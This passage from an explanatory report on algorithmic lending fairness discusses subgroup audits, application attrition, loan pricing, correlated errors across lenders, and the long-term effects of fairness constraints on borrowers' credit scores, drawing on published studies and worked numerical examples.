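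Improvements can also help some members of a group more than others. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of social programs in Colombia and Costa Rica in which AI-based targeting reduced errors by 5.7% to 22.6%, depending on where people lived, their sex and their family situation.

### How small can a subgroup be?

The main objection to subgroup audits is that small samples make error rates imprecise. If a lender approves 40 of 50 creditworthy applicants in a subgroup, the measured true-positive rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 69% to 91%. Narrowing it to 3 points either way requires about 680 creditworthy applicants. Denial rates are easier to estimate for small subgroups because the calculation includes all applicants, not just the creditworthy ones.

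Subgroups shrink quickly as an auditor adds attributes. Two sexes, five racial groups, four age bands, four income bands, three lengths of credit history and two types of location (urban and rural) produce 960 combinations. Even with 48,000 creditworthy applicants, each combination would contain an average of only 50. If the auditor also counts broader subgroups, such as all rural women or all young people with low incomes, the number of subgroups rises to 5,399.

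Testing so many subgroups produces false alarms. Suppose a lender treats all 960 combinations identically and approves 80% of creditworthy applicants in each. With 50 such applicants per combination, tests at the usual 5% level would flag about 48 combinations by chance. The lowest approval rate would probably be about 60%, so an auditor who reported the worst subgroup would report a false 20-point gap.

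A common correction divides the 5% allowance for error by the number of tests. With 960 tests, the auditor could call a gap real for a subgroup of 50 only if it differed from the overall rate by about 23 points. The 15-point shortfall of the rural women in the first example would then be too small to count as evidence.

Kearns and colleagues acknowledge that anyone can accuse an imperfect model of unfairness toward the "subgroup" of people it got wrong. They therefore limit the search to subgroups with simple definitions fixed before the audit. The amount of data required then grows roughly in line with the number of attributes rather than the number of subgroups, which doubles with each added yes-or-no attribute. But that guarantee applies to the gap weighted by subgroup size, so it provides little information about small subgroups.

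Setting a minimum subgroup size is the simplest protection against false alarms. Narla's minimum of 30 test records removed the most absurd results, but a true-positive rate of 80% measured on 30 people is still uncertain by about 14 points either way. A higher minimum gives more reliable figures but leaves more people out of the audit. Combining several years of data can allow some of them to be included. A subgroup with 50 creditworthy applicants a quarter has 600 after three years, which reduces the uncertainty to about 3 points if the lender's rules have not changed much.

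Pooled estimates let an auditor include small subgroups by using data from larger ones. The auditor moves each subgroup's measured rate toward the rate for similar applicants, and moves it further when the subgroup is small. Suppose the overall rate is 80% and true rates typically vary by about 5 points between subgroups. A measured rate of 65% would become about 73% for a subgroup of 50 and about 67% for a subgroup of 500. Pooling reduces false alarms, but it can also hide a subgroup inside the average again. In the first example, the rates for women and for rural applicants are both 80%, so pooling would move the estimate for rural women toward 80%.

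Auditors can also name a limited number of subgroups in advance, based on past discrimination, complaints or what they know about the product. With 12 named subgroups of 200 creditworthy applicants each, the corrected test would detect gaps of about 8 points. It would miss any subgroup that the auditors had not named. Grazioso and colleagues take an intermediate approach, explicitly measuring every combination of a chosen set of attributes.

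An auditor can also look for unexpected subgroups by searching one half of the data for the worst-off subgroup, then checking that subgroup's rate in the other half. If the lender treats everyone alike, a subgroup that showed 60% by chance in the first half will probably show about 80% in the second. Rural women with a true rate of 65% would stay near 65%.

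## What happens to applicants before, after and beyond one lender's decision?

An error rate covers only people who applied to a lender and received a decision. Some creditworthy people never apply, some give up partway, and some turn down the loan after approval. In the invented example below, the lender approves the same share of creditworthy applicants in both groups, but 70% of creditworthy people who want a loan get one in group A, compared with 50% in group B.

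| Creditworthy people who | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Want a loan | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Apply | 900 | 800 |
| Stay until the lender decides | 800 | 600 |
| Get approval | 720 | 540 |
| Take the loan | 700 | 500 |

The lender denies a tenth of the creditworthy people it decides on in each group (80 of 800 in A and 60 of 600 in B), so it satisfies equal opportunity. The 20-point gap comes entirely from the other stages. Adding unfinished applications to the denominator is more misleading, because the false denial rate becomes 8.9% in A (80 of 900) and 7.5% in B (60 of 800). The lender then appears to favor B, even though B loses more people.

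### Four ways out of a mortgage application

Meehan and Park (2025), in *Racial Disparities in the Mortgage Application Process*, measured these losses in HMDA records of more than 37 million applications from 2018 to 2024. They looked at four points where an application can end without a loan and compared applicants with similar personal, loan, lender and neighborhood characteristics.

| How the application ends | Black borrowers compared with white borrowers |
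|---|---|
| The applicant never completes it | 41% more likely |
| The applicant withdraws it | 13% more likely |
| The lender denies it | 78% more likely |
| The borrower rejects an approved loan | 25% more likely |

With all the exits combined, Black borrowers had 61% higher odds of ending up without financing. Hispanic applicants and people who did not report their race also faced higher risks, and the disparities persisted during and after the COVID pandemic.

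The percentages come from logistic regression, which estimates odds, so they probably overstate the difference in probabilities. If a white applicant has a 12% chance of denial, 78% higher odds give a similar Black applicant a chance of about 19.5%, which is 1.6 times as high. Differences in credit scores, which are missing from these records, could explain part of the gap in denials.

The other three exits are harder to interpret. A person may withdraw because a better offer came along, because the house sale fell through, or because the loan officer hinted that a refusal was coming. Two findings suggest that the application process matters. Black borrowers had lower odds of leaving an application incomplete when they applied for FHA loans, and they were more likely to withdraw from small lenders. Meehan and Park think product design, paperwork and customer service may therefore affect who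 reaches a decision. The six measures that Elzayn and colleagues compared leave out everyone whose application ended before a decision.

### Discouragement

A person who decides not to apply leaves no application record, so the evidence on discouragement is indirect. Some of the best evidence comes from people who did get a mortgage. The Philadelphia Fed's *Do Mortgage Borrowing Experiences Differ by Race and Ethnicity?* (2025) used a national survey of recent borrowers. Among those with a conventional loan to buy a home, Black borrowers were about 20 percentage points more likely than comparable white borrowers to report a delay in closing.

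Negative experiences made borrowers less willing to return to the mortgage market. Borrowers who had a delay when they bought their home were much less likely to refinance later, when interest rates fell. For example, on a new 30-year loan of $250,000, the monthly payment is about $1,663 at 7% interest and $1,419 at 5.5%, so an owner who keeps the higher rate pays about $244 more each month. This borrower would still count as a success in an equal opportunity test of the original decision.

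Homeowners who do return to lenders may face a wider racial gap in rejection rates than they did when buying. *Racial Disparities in Access to Home Equity* (Conklin, Gerardi and Lambie-Hanson, 2023) found that from 2018 to 2021 lenders rejected 44% of Black homeowners' applications to borrow against their homes and 23% of white homeowners'. The usual underwriting factors account for a significant part of the difference.

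None of this measures how many creditworthy people never applied for a first loan. If a lender's reputation discourages people it would have refused from applying, its denial rate falls and its record looks better.

### Price and loan size

An approval is an approval whether the loan costs 6% or 30%. Suppose a lender approves everyone, loses the whole loan when a borrower defaults, and charges just enough to get its money back plus 5%. For a borrower whose chance of default is d, it charges

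Interest rate = 1.05 / (1 − d) − 1

A lender uses a crude model that gives every borrower a 10% chance of default, so it charges everyone 16.7% interest. It then buys a better model that separates borrowers with a 5% chance of default from those with a 15% chance. The safer borrowers now pay 10.5% and the riskier ones 23.5%. If three-quarters of group A and a quarter of group B are in the safer set, the average rate falls to 13.8% in A and rises to 20.3% in B. Equalized odds holds under both models because the lender approves everyone.

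Most of group B is worse off under the new prices than before, and no comparison of approvals and denials would show this. Some people would still call the new prices fair because they reflect risk accurately.

*Fairness under Competition* (Gradwohl, Shapira and Tenneholtz, 2025) cites two 2022 papers as evidence that minority applicants faced both more rejections and higher interest rates when algorithms helped make lending decisions. The two papers are *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, by Bartlett and colleagues, and *Predictably Unequal?*, by Fuster and colleagues, which studies the effects of machine learning on credit markets.

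More recent evidence covers nearly the whole US mortgage market and includes information on borrowers' creditworthiness that earlier industry-wide application data lacked. Lewis-Faupel and Tenev (2024), in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending*, found large racial and ethnic gaps in approval and pricing. The gaps shrank when they compared borrowers with similar creditworthiness, but remained large enough to matter economically. Hurtado and Sakong, however, found that minority and white borrowers paid nearly the same, so the evidence on pricing gaps is less settled than the evidence on denial gaps.

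Error rates also don't reflect loan size. If a lender offers $5,000 to someone who asked for $10,000, the application still counts as approved. Gradwohl and colleagues mention press reports from 2019 that credit card issuers gave women lower limits than men. An issuer could do this while approving women and men at the same rate.

Some lenders may be able to screen applicants with few refusals. *Screening with Price and Data* models a market in which, under some conditions, lenders screen only through price. In its simulations, fitted to figures from an online lender, better data can also raise a lender's default rate, because the lender may do best by accepting a weaker pool of applicants.

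### When two lenders refuse the same people

A wrongful refusal does less harm if another lender approves the applicant. Suppose two lenders each refuse 20% of creditworthy applicants in both groups, and everyone applies to both lenders. If the lenders' mistakes are independent in group A but identical in group B, both lenders refuse 4% of creditworthy applicants in group A and 20% in group B.

| Out of 1,000 creditworthy people | Group A | Group B |
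|---|---|---|
| Lender 1 refuses | 200 | 200 |
| Lender 2 refuses | 200 | 200 |
| Get two offers | 640 | 800 |
| Get one offer | 320 | 0 |
| **Get no offer** | **40** | **200** |

Both lenders satisfy equal opportunity, but 4% of creditworthy people in A and 20% in B can't borrow from either. An auditor who examined each lender separately would find nothing wrong. Both groups also receive the same total number of offers, 1,600 each.

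Gradwohl and colleagues call the missing condition "equal opportunity under competition". It requires that creditworthy people in each group have the same chance of at least one offer. For two lenders with false denial rates β₁ and β₂,

Share refused by both = β₁β₂ + ρσ₁σ₂

where σ is √(β(1 − β)) for each lender, and ρ is the correlation between their decisions about the group's creditworthy members. It is 0 when the mistakes are independent and 1 when they are identical. With both false denial rates at 20%, the share is 4% plus 16% times ρ, so a correlation of 0.5 would leave 12% without an offer. The gap between two groups is σ₁σ₂ times the difference in their correlations, or 16 points in the example.

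When lenders become more accurate, the gap shrinks in percentage points but grows in relative terms. If each lender wrongly refuses 5% of creditworthy applicants, 0.25% of those in A and 5% of those in B get no offer. The gap is then 4.75 points, but creditworthy people in B are 20 times as likely as those in A to get no offer, up from 5 times.

In a hypothetical case in *Fairness under Competition*, two lenders' mistakes are more alike for one group because each lender has too little of its own data on that group, so both buy the same outside model for it. Each has plenty of its own data on the other group. The premise is plausible in mortgage lending, where Blattner and Nelson found that lenders face more uncertainty about historically under-served groups, but the paper does not measure how often lenders buy shared models for this reason. *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025),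 also theoretical, similarly concludes that in markets with few decision-makers, correlation between their rankings makes the overall outcome more efficient but can increase inequality if it is stronger for one group.

A gap can also open when the lenders' mistakes are uncorrelated, if one group has fewer lenders to choose from. Suppose both lenders serve everyone in A, but half of B can reach only one of them. Mistakes then leave 4% of A and 12% of B without an offer, because people with a single lender have no second chance.

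Applicants who could reach several lenders may also not try them. Kashyap, Kovner and Weinstein, in a 2026 working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, studied business loans from the largest US banks. Interest rates varied widely between similar loans, apparently for reasons other than risk. From that variation, they estimate that more than a third of firms behave as if they don't shop around at all, and that half get only two quotes. Smaller and riskier firms had the highest search costs. The researchers observed the rates but inferred the number of quotes from a model, and they studied firms, not households. Still, their results suggest that the option of trying another bank gives weaker protection to the borrowers most likely to need it.

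The example treats one offer as being as good as two. If a second offer has some value, perhaps because it lets the borrower bargain, that partly compensates group B, since more of its members have two offers. The groups would benefit equally if two offers were worth exactly twice as much as one. That seems unlikely for a mortgage, because the first offer is what lets a family buy the house.

### Can fairer lenders make a less fair market?

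Correcting each lender separately can open a gap in the market as a whole. In an example from Gradwohl and colleagues, two lenders each refuse 10% of creditworthy people in group A and 20% in group B. In A they wrongly refuse the same people, while in B only half of the creditworthy people refused by one lender are also refused by the other, so 10% of creditworthy people in each group get no offer. Each lender then satisfies equal opportunity by approving randomly chosen people it had refused in B, until its false denial rate there is also 10%. If the lenders choose independently, the share of creditworthy people without an offer falls to 2.5% in B but stays at 10% in A.

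No one has lost an offer, and many creditworthy people in B have gained one. The change is therefore hard to see as harmful, even though the market has become less fair by the paper's measure.

In another of the paper's examples, equalizing error rates leaves some people worse off. Lender 1 serves both groups, while lender 2 serves only group B and never makes a mistake. Lender 1 makes no mistakes about group A but wrongly refuses 20% of creditworthy people in B, all of whom can borrow from lender 2. At first, every creditworthy person can therefore get a loan. If lender 1 equalizes its error rates by raising the false denial rate in A to 20%, a fifth of creditworthy people in A can no longer get a loan, and nobody in B gains access to one. This is levelling down, but it would look like an improvement in fairness if judged only from lender 1's own records.

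To see how often corrections backfire, Gradwohl and colleagues simulated pairs of competing lenders using about 890,000 Lending Club loans from 2007 to 2015. The public data contain no demographic information, so they compared borrowers with and without a mortgage. In three experiments where both lenders served everyone, correcting each lender separately widened the market-wide gap in over three-quarters of runs when the models were trained on 300 loans. With 100,000 loans, the gap widened in 30%, 16% and 17% of runs. The gaps could be tiny. In one run the paper describes, the market-wide gap rose from 0.02 to 0.44 percentage points. The simulation shows that the problem can arise with real loan data, but not that it is large, and it provides little evidence about race.

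### Do shared models reject the same people?

The best observed evidence comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers, all of which used screening models from one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and a model for each position either recommended them or did not. On average, the models turned down 41.8% of applications.

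Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any of them. As a rough comparison, if every position had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, fewer than 2 in 10,000 would have been rejected from all ten. Some of the excess arose because 42 of the models screened for more than one company, so a person who failed such a model at one company also failed it at the others. But different models also repeatedly rejected the same people. Applicants would need to submit 25 applications each to bring the share rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

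Bommasani and colleagues also reanalyzed an earlier experiment that had sent 83,000 applications to 108 large companies. Assuming that employers decided independently, they could predict the rate of rejection by every employer very accurately, which suggests that the pattern isn't just a feature of job markets. They then ran every applicant through every pymetrics model and found that each person would have passed at least one, but would have had to find it.

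Different models can agree almost as much as copies of one model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated 20 firms that each picked a language model at random to rank the same job applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings were unrelated. Some agreement is desirable, because good models should agree about who is unqualified, so the 20% can't all be mistakes.

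Nobody has published comparable records for lending. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) uses loan approvals as an example in arguing that applying elsewhere protects people much less when lenders rely on one model, but its argument is theoretical. A credit version of the pymetrics study would have to follow the same applicants across lenders and learn whether they would have repaid, which the selective labels problem makes difficult.

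*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions the comparison with independent decisions. People make correlated mistakes too, because they share a culture, biases and information, and separate algorithms often learn from overlapping data. In the two-lender example, a correlation of 0.4 between the lenders' mistakes in group A would raise the share of its creditworthy members left without an offer from 4% to 10.4%, and the gap with group B would shrink from 16 percentage points to less than 10. The paper also argues that market forces make shared models less harmful than simple examples suggest. In credit, the obvious force is profit, since a third lender could make money by lending to the 200 creditworthy people whom both lenders refuse.

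### What the third lender charges

Farboodi, Kondor and Kurlat analyze what happens in theory when other lenders can step in, in *Credit Markets with New Screening Technologies* (2026) and an earlier draft, *Equilibrium Spillover of Big Data* (2025). Borrowers in their model differ in whether they will repay and in how hard that is to tell, which the economists call "opacity". A person with irregular but honest income, for instance, may be opaque because a basic check may misread their paperwork.

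Lenders' mistakes overlap in a particular way. If a lender with a weak screening method correctly recognizes a good borrower, every lender with a better method does too. If a better lender gets someone wrong, so do all the weaker ones. Borrowers start with the cheapest lender and move on to a more expensive one after each refusal. The market then splits into three parts:

- Lenders with basic screening offer one low rate and refuse good borrowers who are too opaque for them.
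- Lenders with expensive, precise screening find some of those borrowers, and charge more the more opaque they are.
- Lenders at the top rate approve applicants without screening, and the rate has to cover many defaults.

*Lending models that make similar mistakes can reshape borrowing costs* (Nordqvist, 2026) presents a baseline model in which every borrower eventually gets credit. Such a market would perfectly satisfy equal opportunity under competition, because every creditworthy person gets an offer. Borrowers bear the cost of the shared mistakes through the interest rate. The model has no racial groups, but if thin credit files made good borrowers in one group more opaque to lenders, that group would pay more interest for the same repayment record.

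When lenders are just as accurate but make independent mistakes, the split disappears and rates rise smoothly. Nordqvist reports that correlated mistakes can raise the average rate while lowering the rate charged at a given level of screening. Suppose half of borrowers pay 10% and half pay 20%, for an average of 15%. If the two rates fall to 9% and 19%, but 70% of borrowers now pay the higher one, the average rises to 16%.

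Better technology can help or hurt the borrowers who pay the highest rates, depending on whom it makes easier to assess. Farboodi and colleagues treat AI as a tool that makes the most opaque borrowers cheaper to screen. New lenders then win some of these borrowers from lenders that do not screen, which must cut their rates to keep lending. Open banking, under which banks share customers' data at the customers' request, mainly makes transparent borrowers cheaper to assess. If the sharing is limited, new lenders with basic methods mistakenly take on many bad borrowers, which improves the pool left for the most expensive lenders. If the sharing is wider, the new lenders pick out more of the good borrowers, so the remaining pool gets worse and the people in it pay more.

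The Becker Friedman Institute's *Competition and Selection in Credit Markets* reports that in US auto lending, more competition is associated with higher prices where borrowers are high-risk. It suggests that lenders could get better results at lower cost by developing screening methods together. This would make their mistakes more alike, but a shared model can make up for that if it is accurate enough. If two lenders share a model that wrongly denies 4% of creditworthy applicants, that 4% gets no offer from either lender. The same share would get no offer from two lenders that each wrongly deny 20% independently.

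## Do fairness constraints leave borrowers better off over time?

The measures discussed so far treat an approved loan as a benefit, whatever happens afterward. A borrower who repays builds a better credit record, but one who defaults may end up worse off than if the lender had refused the loan. If a fairness requirement leads a lender to approve more people in a disadvantaged group, the group's credit standing can rise or fall, depending on how many of the new borrowers repay.

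### How a loan changes a credit score

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, put this idea into a simple model. Each group has a distribution of credit scores, where π(x) is the share of its members with score x. The lender approves people with that score with probability τ(x), which in practice means setting a cutoff for each group. A person with score x repays with probability ρ(x). If repayment changes the score by c₊ points and default changes it by c₋, the expected change from a loan is

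Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) + c₋(1 − ρ(x))

Suppose repayment adds 75 points to a borrower's credit score and default subtracts 150, the values Liu and colleagues used in their experiment with real credit scores. The expected change in score is then Δ(x) = 225ρ(x) − 150, where ρ(x) is the chance of repayment, so a loan raises the expected score only if that chance is above two-thirds. Someone with a 90% chance of repaying gains 52.5 points on average, and someone with a 50% chance loses 37.5.

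The change in the group's average score is the sum over everyone the lender approves:

Δμ = Σ π(x)τ(x)Δ(x)

If Δμ, the change in the group's average score, is positive, the group improves. If it is zero, the group stagnates, and if it is negative, the group suffers what the paper calls "active harm". The group suffers "relative harm" if it does worse than it would have under a lender that seeks only profit, even if its average score still rises.

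A lender that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan breaks even on applicants with an 80% chance of repaying. Applicants with a 67% to 80% chance would on average gain from a loan the lender does not want to make. A fairness requirement can help a group by getting loans to these people, but it lowers the group's average score if it also leads to loans for many people whose chance of repaying is below 67%.

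### The outcome curve

Liu and colleagues' "outcome curve" plots Δμ against the share of a group that the lender approves, starting with the people most likely to repay. The table shows this curve for an invented group B of 1,000 people, divided into five sets of 200.

| Share of B approved | Chance of repaying among the last 200 added | Average score change for those 200 | Average score change across all of B |
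|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | +52.5 | +10.5 |
| 40% | 70% | +7.5 | +12.0 |
| 60% | 60% | −15.0 | +9.0 |
| 80% | 50% | −37.5 | +1.5 |
| 100% | 30% | −82.5 | −15.0 |

A lender that breaks even at 80% approves only the first 200 people, and B's average score rises by 10.5 points. Approving more people raises the average further as long as the share of B approved stays below 50%, and the gain is largest at 40%. Between 50% and about 82%, the average still rises, but by less than 10.5 points, so B suffers relative harm. Above 82%, the average falls.

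B's position on this curve under a fairness criterion depends on the other group. Suppose group A is nine times as large, and the profit-seeking lender approves 85% of A's members overall and 90% of its creditworthy members. Most of the lender's profit comes from A, so it loses the least profit if it meets either criterion by lowering B's cutoff and leaving A's unchanged.

- Under demographic parity, the lender approves 85% of B, and B's average score falls by 2.6 points.
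- Under equal opportunity, it must approve 90% of B's creditworthy members. It has to approve 80% of B to do that, and the average score rises by only 1.5 points.

Demographic parity therefore causes active harm here, and equal opportunity causes relative harm. If the lender approved only 53% of A's creditworthy members, equal opportunity would instead put B at the 40% share, which is the top of its curve.

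Liu and colleagues prove that demographic parity and equal opportunity can each lead to improvement, stagnation or decline for the disadvantaged group, and that neither is always better for that group. Equal opportunity is safer in one common case, where the groups' score distributions have the same shape but one is lower. Because it requires fewer extra loans in this case, it can avoid active harm where demographic parity causes it.

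Equal opportunity can also reduce lending to the disadvantaged group. Suppose half of B has a 95% chance of repaying and the other half has a 10% chance, while 60% of A has a 90% chance and the rest have a 70% chance. The profit-seeking lender approves 50% of B and 60% of A. It approves 90% of the people in B who would repay, compared with 66% in A, because repayment chances vary more within B and good risks are therefore easier to identify. To equalize these rates, the lender must approve more people in A or fewer in B. The paper proves that in such cases a profit-seeking lender approves fewer people in the disadvantaged group than it would without the requirement.

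The profit-seeking lender never causes active harm in this model, but only because Liu and colleagues assume that any loan the lender expects to profit from also raises the borrower's expected score. This assumption holds for a lender that needs an 80% chance of repayment. It fails for a high-cost lender that can profit from borrowers with a 55% chance, since those borrowers' scores fall by 26 points on average.

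### If a refusal does damage too

Another assumption in the model is that a refusal leaves the applicant's score unchanged on average. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a refused application can lower a score slightly, but they consider the effect small compared with that of a default. A refusal might do more harm indirectly, for instance if the applicant turns to a more expensive lender or falls behind on other bills. The paper explains how to include such harm by comparing a person's outcomes after approval and after refusal.

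Suppose each refusal costs 30 points. A loan is then better than a refusal for anyone with a repayment chance above 53%, and the profit-only rule drops from best to worst for group B:

| Rule | Share of B approved | Average change if a refusal costs nothing | Average change if a refusal costs 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 20% | +10.5 | −13.5 |
| Equal opportunity | 80% | +1.5 | −4.5 |
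| Demographic parity | 85% | −2.6 | −7.1 |

In this example, equal opportunity leaves B better off than the profit-only rule if a refusal harms an applicant by more than 15 points, and demographic parity does if the harm is more than about 20. The claim that fairness criteria harm a group by lending too much therefore depends heavily on the assumption that refusals are harmless. The cost tables for equal opportunity reflect the same assumption when they assign zero to refused applicants who would have defaulted.

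The average change in score, Δμ, can also hide how gains and losses are spread. When the lender approves 80% of B, 540 people each gain 75 points and 260 each lose 150, for an average gain of 1.5 points. Under the profit-only rule, 180 people gain and 20 lose. People would disagree about whether lending to 360 more creditworthy people justifies 240 more defaults.

Errors in the scores can strengthen the case for a fairness criterion. If a lender systematically underestimates how likely a group is to repay, it lends the group too little and starts further to the left on the outcome curve, so it can make more extra loans before they do harm. Liu and colleagues prove that such underestimation narrows the range of cases in which fairness criteria cause decline. But this argument depends on the direction of the error, which has to be checked. When Elzayn and colleagues trained a mortgage model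 without race, it made the opposite mistake and underestimated the risk of Black applicants.

### The test on real credit scores

Liu and colleagues applied the model to the 2003 TransUnion scores that Hardt and colleagues had used, limited to Black and white people. They assumed that a repaid loan adds 75 points and a default costs 150, and they tried two lenders:

| A default costs the lender | Profit only | Equal opportunity | Demographic parity |
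|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times what a repaid loan earns | No active harm | No active harm | Black borrowers' average score falls |
| 10 times what a repaid loan earns | No active harm | No active harm | No active harm |

For the first lender, equal opportunity changed Black borrowers' average score about as much as the profit-only rule did. The second lender was so cautious that even demographic parity did not push its lending into the harmful range.

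The scores and repayment rates are real, but the experiment did not follow anyone who received a loan, and it assumed how much repayment or default would change a borrower's score. The data also count trouble on any account as default, which probably overstates the risk of a new loan. At a score of 620, the expected gain from a loan is 34.5 points with the data's 18% default rate and 70.5 points with the rate of about 2% for a single new loan. If the lower rate is closer to the truth, a lender could lower its cutoff much further before the average borrower lost out.

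### When a fairer rule also pays the lender

Borrowers who repay may come back as better customers, so a lender can gain later from loans that look unprofitable now. Valdrighi and colleagues work out when this happens in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*. In their model, the lender chooses how much weight to give fairness relative to its own losses, then uses today's applicants to find the best score cutoffs for that weight. The applicants' scores then change, and the same people apply again under the same cutoffs.

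Suppose a lender earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, so it expects to break even on an applicant with an 80% chance of repaying. Suppose also that repaying this loan would raise the applicant's chance of repaying the next one to 88%. The next loan would then be worth 0.88 − (4 × 0.12) = 0.4 to the lender. If the applicant defaults, the lender can refuse the next application and lose nothing more. Approving the applicant today is therefore worth an expected 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 in the next round. If the lender refuses today, the applicant returns with at best the same 80% chance, and the next round is worth nothing to the lender.

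The paper considers cases where approving disadvantaged applicants at the break-even point leaves them cheaper to serve than refusing them would. It proves that if a lender in this position gives fairness little or no weight, some fairer rule would do at least as well in the second round on both the lender's losses and fairness, and better on one of them. This holds for a "Rawlsian" lender, which tries to reduce the burden on the worse-off group and never approves fewer people in either group as a result.

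An "egalitarian" lender tries to close the gap between the groups, and can do so partly by refusing more people in the better-off group. The result then also requires that the lender gain more on the disadvantaged group than it loses on the other group, and that the disadvantaged group not overtake the other.

Valdrighi and colleagues tested this on the TransUnion scores, with a default costing the lender five times what a repaid loan earned. They assumed that a default lowered a score by 150 points and a refusal lowered it by 50. The more a borrower gained by repaying, the further the lender had to lower its cutoff for Black applicants before no fairer rule could beat its own for both sides:

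| Points gained by repaying | Cutoff for Black applicants, profit only | Cutoff at the smallest fairness weight that no fairer rule beats |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | about 655 | about 620 |
| 75 | about 655 | about 580 |
| 150 | about 655 | about 550 |

The cutoff for white applicants did not change. When the lender instead tried to equalize refusal rates, with repayment adding 75 points to a borrower's score, it raised the white cutoff from about 600 to as high as 700. White applicants made up 88% of the population, so the loss on them outweighed the gain. The lender did best in the second round by ignoring fairness.

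These comparisons cover only the second round, so they omit whatever the lender loses in the first by approving people below its break-even point. They also leave out any harm that approval does to the borrower, so someone who defaults counts as worse off only if the lender refuses their next application.

A lender's results can even improve because borrowers become worse off. This happened when Valdrighi and colleagues judged the lender by accuracy, counting both defaults and refusals of creditworthy people as mistakes. In an extreme test, a default lowered a borrower's score by 150 points and nothing could raise it. As the lender gave fairness more weight, it approved more Black applicants who were likely to default, and their average chance of repaying fell. The lender's accuracy still improved, because people who had defaulted were now below the cutoff and refusing them was more often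 correct. The apparent benefit disappeared when Valdrighi and colleagues counted only the gains and losses on loans the lender made.

A measure based on false denials has a similar weakness. Suppose a lender refuses 100 applicants, 80 of whom are creditworthy. If the refusal damages their finances so badly that only 10 would repay a loan when they apply again, refusing them all a second time produces 10 false denials instead of 80, even though nobody got a loan. Valdrighi and colleagues show that where refusals do more damage than defaults, a lender can reduce its later false denials by refusing more people. Their measure is the variant of equal opportunity that averages over the whole group.

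### Eutopia, a simulated lending market

Two rounds are too few to show what happens when a lender's behavior changes how often people apply. Palit, Das and colleagues (2026) built a simulator for this in *Simulating Eutopia*. It contains 12,000 men and 12,000 women, whose starting wealth comes from US income data. Men start out wealthier on average. People apply more often when their group is wealthier and when the lender has recently approved others in it.

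Loans average about $30,000. The lender earns 18% on a repaid loan and loses the whole amount on a default, so it breaks even on applicants with a default risk of about 15%, which is also the average risk. A borrower who repays gains 17% of the loan in wealth. The lender is a program that learns by trial and error to maximize profit plus a fairness term, and it accounts for how the population will react. The fairness term is based on either the groups' true-positive rates or their average wealth. For each measure, Palit and colleagues tried rewarding a higher total across both groups, a higher figure for the worse-off group, and a smaller gap between the groups.

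Under all three versions based on true-positive rates, between 15% and 26% of each group never received a loan. Under the wealth-based versions, everyone or nearly everyone got at least one, except that 6% of men got none when the lender maximized total wealth. The table compares the versions that shrink a gap, including two ways of setting the weight on equal wealth.

| Lender's aim | Profit (millions) | Men and women who never got a loan | Men's wealth gain divided by women's |
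|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 7.50 | not listed | 4.7 |
| Profit and equal true-positive rates | 7.44 | 24% and 21% | 4.0 |
| Profit and equal wealth, weight adjusted automatically | 1.30 | 0% and 0% | 1.06 |
| Profit and equal wealth, weight fixed in advance | 4.91 | 1% and 1% | 1.05 |

Equal opportunity cost the lender almost nothing and changed little. The lender approved 65% of applications from each group and met the requirement early, after which the fairness term had no further effect. But men applied almost four times as often as women, so they received almost four times as many loans, and the wealth gap kept growing. This is the problem of unequal application again, but here the lender's earlier decisions helped cause it.

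To equalize wealth, the lender gave up about a third of the maximum profit when the weight was fixed in advance. With the automatic adjustment, it gave up more than four-fifths, because it lent to nearly everyone who applied.

The simulator makes broad lending look better because a borrower who defaults in Eutopia loses nothing. Every extra loan therefore either helps or makes no difference, and the outcome curve never turns downward. In Liu and colleagues' model, the same extra loans could lower the group's average. The finding that wealth-based lenders reached nearly everyone is therefore much weaker evidence that those people would be better off.

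The results also depend on how the lender learns. A simpler learner that did not account for the population's reactions approved nearly everyone under all three true-positive-rate objectives, so equal opportunity does not by itself exclude a fifth of the population. Men's wealth still grew about ten times as fast as women's under that lender. Aiming to raise the poorer group's wealth can also lead to imbalance. The lender with this aim kept favoring women after their wealth had overtaken men's, and made 790 loans per woman and 80 per man. The simulation is stylized, since real borrowers do not take out hundreds of $30,000 loans.

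### What happens when lenders approve people at random

Random approval can show whether applicants who would otherwise be refused repay their loans, and how the loans affect them. If a lender approves some marginal applicants by lottery and refuses the rest, the difference in later outcomes between the two groups is the effect of approval, which has to be assumed in the models.

In the best-known trial, published by Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman in 2010, a South African consumer lender randomly approved some applicants it had narrowly rejected. Six to twelve months later, the approved applicants were better off on average than those who stayed rejected across a wide range of outcomes, even though the loans cost about 200% a year. They were more likely to have kept their jobs and less likely to have gone hungry, but they also reported more stress.

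Later trials were less encouraging. In the Philippines, Karlan and Zinman studied 1,601 applicants for small business loans averaging $225. Those who got loans coped better with risk and found it easier to borrow from friends and family, but they ran fewer businesses than the comparison group and reported slightly lower well-being. In Bosnia, Britta Augsburg and colleagues followed applicants whom a microfinance lender would normally have narrowly rejected. Approval led to more self-employment, but the researchers found no rise in total household income and some evidence that people cut their spending and savings.

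Jeremy Burke and colleagues came closer to testing the score model itself in a US trial. They encouraged randomly chosen credit union members to take a "credit builder" loan, which the borrower pays off before receiving the money. On average, the loan had no effect on credit scores, but some people's scores rose and others' fell, depending on whether they already had installment loans. Some of those who did fell behind on their existing debts. The same loan can therefore raise one person's score and lower another's even if both started with the same score, whereas in the model of Liu and colleagues the expected change depends only on the starting score.

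None of these trials imposed a fairness criterion or compared racial groups. They suggest that marginal applicants can gain a good deal even from expensive credit, but can also gain little or get into trouble with other lenders as a result. To find where its own outcome curve turns downward, a lender would need a trial with its own loans and applicants.

### Lower cutoffs for lower-income areas

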